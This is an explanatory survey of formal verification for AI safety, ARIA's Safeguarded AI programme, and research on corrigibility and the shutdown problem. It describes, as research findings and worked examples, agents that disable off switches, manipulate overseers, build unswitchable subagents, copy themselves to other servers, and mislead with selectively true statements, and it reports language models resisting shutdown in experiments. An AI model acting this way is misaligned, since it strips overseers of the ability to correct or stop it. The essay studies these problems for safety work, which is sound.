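AI has made proofs much easier to produce. In 2024 Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026. By October 2026, Claude had written proofs about 123 software libraries in a few weeks. Verification is also spreading to hardware. *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, by the programming-language researcher Alcides Fonseca, describes a startup that is formalising a low-level language for Nvidia's graphics chips so that it can prove programs for them correct.

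Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs but expected it to help much less with world models and specifications. That still looks right, because an AI can suggest a model of the grid or a rule for the DNA machine, but people have to judge whether it is correct.

Hatfield-Dodds's objection that networks have too many weights to reason about also still holds, since leading language models are far larger than any network in the 2026 verification competition. But it matters less here than for methods that verify the network itself, because the checker examines only the plan, so the island's AI can have any number of weights. The objection matters more when a network has to act too quickly for each action to be proved safe, as in steering a car.

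Tegmark and Omohundro hope to replace large networks entirely by converting them into verified code. They expect no loss of performance because they think networks are better than ordinary code at learning, but not at running what has been learned. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that handwritten or extracted software can match machine learning at the tasks it does best. This doubt is reasonable, because nobody has yet converted a leading language model into readable code of equal ability.

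### Rice's theorem

A more radical objection is that verifying alignment is mathematically impossible. It usually relies on a theorem about properties of what programs do, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program has it.

Suppose, for example, that a perfect checker could determine whether any given program ever sends a harmful message. For any program $P$, we could write a new program that runs $P$ silently and sends a harmful message if and only if $P$ finishes. The checker could then determine whether $P$ finishes by checking the new program, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program.

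Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program. But a verifier can reject any program it can't prove safe. It will then reject some safe programs, but it will never accept an unsafe one. Engineers can also write programs whose safety is easy to prove, as the seL4 team did with its kernel. This is why Omohundro's reply about designing for verification answers the objection from Rice's theorem.

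*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the 2024 paper that recommends AI models that always halt, applies the theorem to AI. It defines alignment as a condition on a model's outputs given its inputs, and examines whether an arbitrary model satisfies it. The result is correct under these definitions, but an "arbitrary" model can be any possible program.

Real language models accept a limited amount of text and can be made to stop after a limited number of tokens. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and accepts at most 1,000 of them, it has about $10^{5000}$ possible inputs. Testing them all would settle whether the model is aligned, so the problem is decidable in principle, but no computer could finish. The definition also assumes a formula for aligned outputs, which nobody has.

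The paper concludes that engineers should build AI systems from operations they have proved to be aligned. This fits the theorem well, but operations that are safe individually can still cause harm when combined, as with the agent that could read a confidential file and then send an email.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) goes further and claims that even if someone built a safe system, proving it safe would be impossible. It quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who points out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. That is a fair warning about world models. The paper also quotes an intuition that nobody can prove anything significant about extremely complex systems. This seems too strong, because Moon and Varshney proved which effects an agent can have, and their proof requires no knowledge of the model inside it.

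### ARIA's £59 million programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, has committed £59 million to turning such ideas into working technology. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build tools for models and proofs, train AI systems to use them, and apply the results to physical systems. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act in the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proofs.

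In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning strand. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Specialised training therefore seemed much less valuable, because ordinary models would probably soon have many of the necessary skills. Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no team, and the agency's technology chief suggested stopping.

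ARIA then dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. The programme had aimed to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than open access through a chat window. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might withhold high-risk AI from open access. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director.

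The programme's second thesis appeared in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that £18 million meant for machine learning has gone to the proof toolkit, and that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient. Ammann cites an earlier American project in which verified software on a crewed helicopter, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

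Balancing a grid remains a later goal. For physical systems controlled by a neural network, Ammann suggests neural certificates. A certificate might be a learned formula that measures how far the grid is from a stable state. If a checker can confirm that this distance always shrinks while the network is in control, the grid will settle into a stable state. AI handles the hard part, which is finding the formula, and nobody has to understand the network's weights. But the proof still assumes that the equations correctly describe the grid.

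ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because AI is changing society sooner than expected and software gives faster feedback. The choice also fits the critics' view, because a firewall's environment is much easier to model than a human body. Ammann accepts that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions" as proofs become easier to produce. The thesis's list of unsolved problems also includes Dickson's question of how to know that a proof is about the system in front of you.

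Another open question in the thesis is how much the programme can rely on AI that may not itself be aligned. For example, an AI that helps write a specification could leave out a requirement.

ARIA's 2026 publications about the programme mostly describe plans and work in progress. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and is now testing AI tools with industrial partners. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several theory projects as closed and others as active. ARIA also offers continuing funding to teams that build and verify security-critical components, and a funding call that ran until July 2026 invited teams to attack such components. Funding these attacks is probably worthwhile, because the attackers will look for weaknesses in the proofs' assumptions.

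## Agents designed to accept shutdown

Dalrymple and colleagues want a simpler backup controller to take over from the AI if a world model turns out to be wrong. The backup controller, like an off switch, works only if the AI does not prevent its use.

An off switch works if people can reach it and pressing it stops the machine. Engineers can build and test one without knowing anything about the AI's goals. But *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that a capable agent might disable the switch, talk people out of pressing it, or build other agents that have no switch. Whether it would depends on its goals. The paper calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists attempts to correct it, including attempts to turn it off or change its goals.

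### Why many goals favour staying on

An agent can resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. Suppose a robot scores 1 point for delivering a coffee, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Disabling its off switch raises its expected score from 0.8 to 1. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal that the robot can pursue only while it is running.

Several theorems make this more precise. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists six assumptions behind one of them, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Under these assumptions, an agent that expects to achieve more by staying on will favour preventing shutdown. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the likely results of its actions, not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button to get them. The theorem would therefore not apply to an agent that training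 had made averse to the act of tampering.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved other theorems by comparing each possible goal with variants that rearrange which outcomes are valuable. They found that most variants favour avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that this tells us little about how any particular agent will behave. That seems right, since training does not pick goals at random. But the coffee argument does not depend on counting goals, and there is now some experimental evidence for the worry. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites experiments in which unfinished tasks led some frontier language models to resist shutdown.

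### The shutdown problem and utility indifference

Soares and colleagues reduce the problem to a single button and five requirements.

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to stop people from pressing it.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to.
4. Any agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

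An obvious approach is to score the agent on its normal goal unless someone presses the shutdown button, and on shutting down if someone does. But it is hard to decide how many points shutting down should earn. Suppose the agent earns 100 points for its work and loses 5 points for blocking the button, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press it.

| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
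|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 95 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 200 | 150 | 95 | 200 |

An agent that expects to earn 100 points from its work could be offered points for being shut down instead. If shutdown earns 20 points, the agent blocks the shutdown button. If shutdown earns 200, the agent presses the button itself, or, if it can't reach the button, it might misbehave on purpose so that people press it. The agent gains nothing by interfering only if shutdown earns exactly 100 points, and this stops being true as soon as the value of its work changes.

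Stuart Armstrong therefore proposed utility indifference, which *Utility indifference* describes as the first technical proposal for solving any part of corrigibility. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives an adjustment whenever someone presses the button:

$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}, a].$$

Here $a$ is the agent's earlier action, $U_N$ is its normal score, and $U_S$ is its score for shutting down. The adjustment makes the agent's expected score the same whether or not someone presses the shutdown button, whatever the agent does. The agent will therefore shut down on request, and it will not give up any of its normal score just to change the chance of a press.

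Two serious problems remain. One is that the agent has no reason to keep the things it builds under control. Suppose it writes software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would lower its normal score by 1 point. Leaving this out would make a shutdown 1,000 points worse, but the adjustment would rise to cover that loss, so the agent leaves it out to keep the 1 point.

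The agent can also gain by arranging when the button gets pressed. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a mechanical arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, when the score is 10. The adjustment then raises the score after a press to 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm even though the arm has no effect on the coin.

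*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) later presented a safety layer that gives the agent an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. Holtman proved that the layer works in a large class of "non-hostile universes", but in a hostile one, outside forces may be strong enough to break it.

### The off-switch game

Utility indifference treats a press of the button as an event to compensate for, while *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats it as information. The paper's robot tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

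Suppose a robot's proposed action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$, and switching itself off is worth 0. A human who always judges correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to that human has an expected value of $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch enabled.

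Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

$$0.6(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4e \times 10 = 6 - 10e.$$

This falls below 2 once $e$ exceeds 0.4, and the robot stops deferring. The robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts is also 0.4. More generally, when gains and losses are equal, a robot that expects an action to be good defers only to people who err less often than it expects to err itself. If it is 99% sure the action is good, it will override anyone who is wrong more than 1% of the time.

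People sometimes want a robot to resist being switched off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But if faulty training has made a robot overconfident, the robot will override the people who could correct it.

According to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it becomes inefficient, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible. In the game, the human's decision is also the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn more in other ways might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

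A deeper objection, made in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024), is that the robot must already have the goal of doing what is best for the user, which seems to require solving alignment first. Soares and colleagues had given the example of an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and might gladly learn from people's reactions, but it would still resist if people tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging them.

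### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

A robot that doesn't initially resist interruption may still learn to avoid it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to switch the robot off and carry it in. The average reward for outdoor work is therefore 0.5, ignoring the time it takes to go out, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A robot that could disable its switch might learn to do that instead.

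Their solution is to make an interruption temporarily replace the robot's choice of action, and to use a learning rule that ignores the replacement. Many such rules estimate the long-term value $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, which brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new situation $s'$, two well-known rules move this estimate towards different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}}).$$

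Suppose the best next action is worth 10, but people interrupt half the time and force an action worth 2. Q-learning still uses 10, because it considers only the best available action. Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so its target averages 6 (before discounting), and it learns to avoid situations where people interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

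The theorem for Q-learning has demanding conditions. The environment must have finitely many situations, each reachable from every other, and the robot must keep trying every action in every situation. Interruptions must therefore sometimes fail to take effect at first, although their success rate may approach 100% over time. Even then, the robot is certain to ignore interruptions only in the limit of endless learning. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the operator has specified the right reward.

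The result doesn't cover policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions and are common in training language models. Thornley and colleagues describe a 2017 test in which Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, allowed shutdown, while the policy-gradient method A2C learned to resist it. They add that an agent that was never rewarded for avoiding shutdown in training might still avoid it afterwards, much as the CoinRun agent pursued the wrong goal despite a correct reward.

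### Agents with no preference about how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) starts from the narrow balance at 100 points in the table. An agent that scores every outcome will almost always prefer either a longer or a shorter run. Thornley proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. In the paper, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

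People can have such preferences too. A person might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No set of scores can represent these choices, because both kinds of mint would need the same score as pistachio, even though the person prefers one to the other. Similarly, making a long run more valuable need not make the agent prefer it to a short one.

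To train this behaviour, Thornley and colleagues let an agent repeat the same task many times without remembering earlier attempts. They multiply its usual reward by

$$\lambda^{N - (i-1)/k},$$

where $i$ is the number of the current attempt, $N$ is how many earlier attempts had the same length, and $k$ is the number of possible lengths. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, suppose the agent has chosen a long run three times and a short run once. On the fifth attempt the factor is 0.9 for a long run and about 1.11 for a short one. The agent can't remember which length is due, so its best policy is to choose the length at random and then do as well as it can within it.

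The first agents collected coins in small grids, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. They scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 means a 50–50 choice between run lengths, while ordinary agents scored 0.20. They collected 90% of the coins available for their chosen length, compared with 94% for ordinary agents.

Thornley argues that if an agent chooses at random between earlier and later shutdown when the outcome of each option is certain, it will never sacrifice anything to change the odds of either when outcomes are uncertain. Such an agent might delay shutdown half the time, but because it is willing to leave the timing to chance, it has no reason to make sacrifices to influence it. The argument depends on two assumptions, that capable agents avoid pointless sacrifices and that resisting shutdown always requires some sacrifice. The second could fail if, for example, copying itself to another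 server made an agent both harder to stop and better at its job.

*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice* reports tests on four language models in October 2026. In one question, a model had to summarise a legal case. It had a 65% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 3, and a 35% chance of a late shutdown, with a score of 9. Spending time on a script would raise the chance of a late shutdown to 75% but lower the scores to 1 and 7. The expected score would rise from 5.1 to 5.5, although the work would be worse at either shutdown time. A model of the kind Thornley wants would not use the script. The table shows how often the models chose to influence shutdown.

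| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Thornley's method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% |

The training had included only questions with certain outcomes, so the improvement is evidence that the habit carries over to uncertain ones. But all four models still sacrificed something to delay shutdown in about two-thirds of their answers or more. They influenced shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so improved the work for at least one of the two shutdown times and harmed it for neither. The theory permits this, but it shows that accepting shutdown depends heavily on resistance requiring a sacrifice.

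The design also gives no guarantee about other agents that the agent creates. One of the researchers acknowledged this in a discussion of the results, but replied that exact copies would share the original agent's preferences and that the original would not give anything up to hide what it was doing.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead rewrites an agent's goal so that the agent accepts changes. In a test where language models had to write code that passed a set of tests, they tried to avoid shutdown far less often when their instructions stated the rewritten goal. This suggests that models can follow such a goal, but not that training would reliably instil it.

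### Nayebi's ranked objectives

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) keeps numerical scores but separates them into five parts, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The parts' weights are far enough apart that the task cannot outweigh the safety parts.

For example, if the weights are 50, 30, 22, 21 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10, waiting for approval earns 50 points and acting without it loses 50, a difference of 100. Truthfulness can change the total by at most 44, irreversible effects by 21 and the task by 20, which add up to 85, so no task is valuable enough to justify acting without approval. LeCun's additive guardrails lack this protection unless engineers choose their weights in a similar way.

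Nayebi proved that, for a single decision, any agent that maximises this total waits for approval, preserves the off switch and tells the truth. This doesn't ensure that people benefit, because the overseer may approve something harmful. Nayebi therefore also assumes that the overseer stops every action with a lower expected value than shutting down.

A further theorem covers many decisions and allows for errors in what the agent has learned. Although the paper's summary speaks of mean squared error, the theorem requires the learned total to be within a fixed distance of the true one in every possible history. That is a much stronger requirement, because a network can be accurate on average and badly wrong in a rare situation. The theorem also requires three safety margins, calculated from the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, to exceed

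$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5),$$

where $B$ is the largest possible task value. One margin is always smaller than $\alpha_4$, while the sum in brackets is more than $4\alpha_4$. The condition can therefore hold only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is below 1, which means that $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. Raising all the weights doesn't help, because both sides grow together. An agent this short-sighted gives a reward two steps away less than 1/81 of its present value, whereas Thornley's coin-collecting agents used a $\gamma$ of 0.95. Even with $\gamma = 0.1$, the bound on the chance of failure over ten steps multiplies the errors by more than a billion. The theorem is therefore of little use for an assistant that plans a long project.

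Soares and colleagues had already rejected adding penalties for deception, because an agent with a reason to deceive would look for methods that the definition of deception missed. Nayebi's weights prevent the task from outweighing a penalty, but the penalty still doesn't apply to deception that its definition leaves out. The truthfulness part checks whether each statement is true, so an agent can still mislead people by choosing which true statements to make.

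### From theorems to trained networks

Each of these results shows that an agent will not resist shutdown if it has a certain structure, which may be a set of preferences, a belief about what people want, or a learning rule. Training can put different goals into the same architecture, so whether a trained network has the required preferences or beliefs has to be tested. Safe interruptibility comes closest to a guarantee by construction, because engineers choose the learning rule and can read its code. But the proof covers agents that store a separate value for every situation and action in a table, which a large neural network can only approximate.

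Testing a network's behaviour may not settle the question either. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of safety tests, including one on interruptions, for language models. Some models did well on the interruption test only because they had misunderstood the environment, and might have resisted interruption if they had understood it better.

Defenders reply that knowing what to train for is itself progress. Nayebi describes what remains as ordinary machine-learning work, such as collecting data that cover enough situations, but this understates the difficulty because alignment must hold in situations nobody foresaw. Thornley gives a better reply. A rule against resisting shutdown is complicated because it must forbid an agent from avoiding shutdown by manipulating its user but allow it to avoid shutdown by doing good work. Choosing at random between run lengths is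 much simpler, and a program can measure the length of a run exactly. Developers are therefore less likely to reward the wrong thing, and the network may be more likely to learn the right one.

Thornley presents the design as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. As a backup, it could be worth having even if it sometimes failed. A precise target also makes mistakes easier to find. The researchers found that their earlier results with language models were partly due to the order of the options, so they repeated the experiments with the order randomised. It is hard to imagine an equally direct check on whether a model is aligned.
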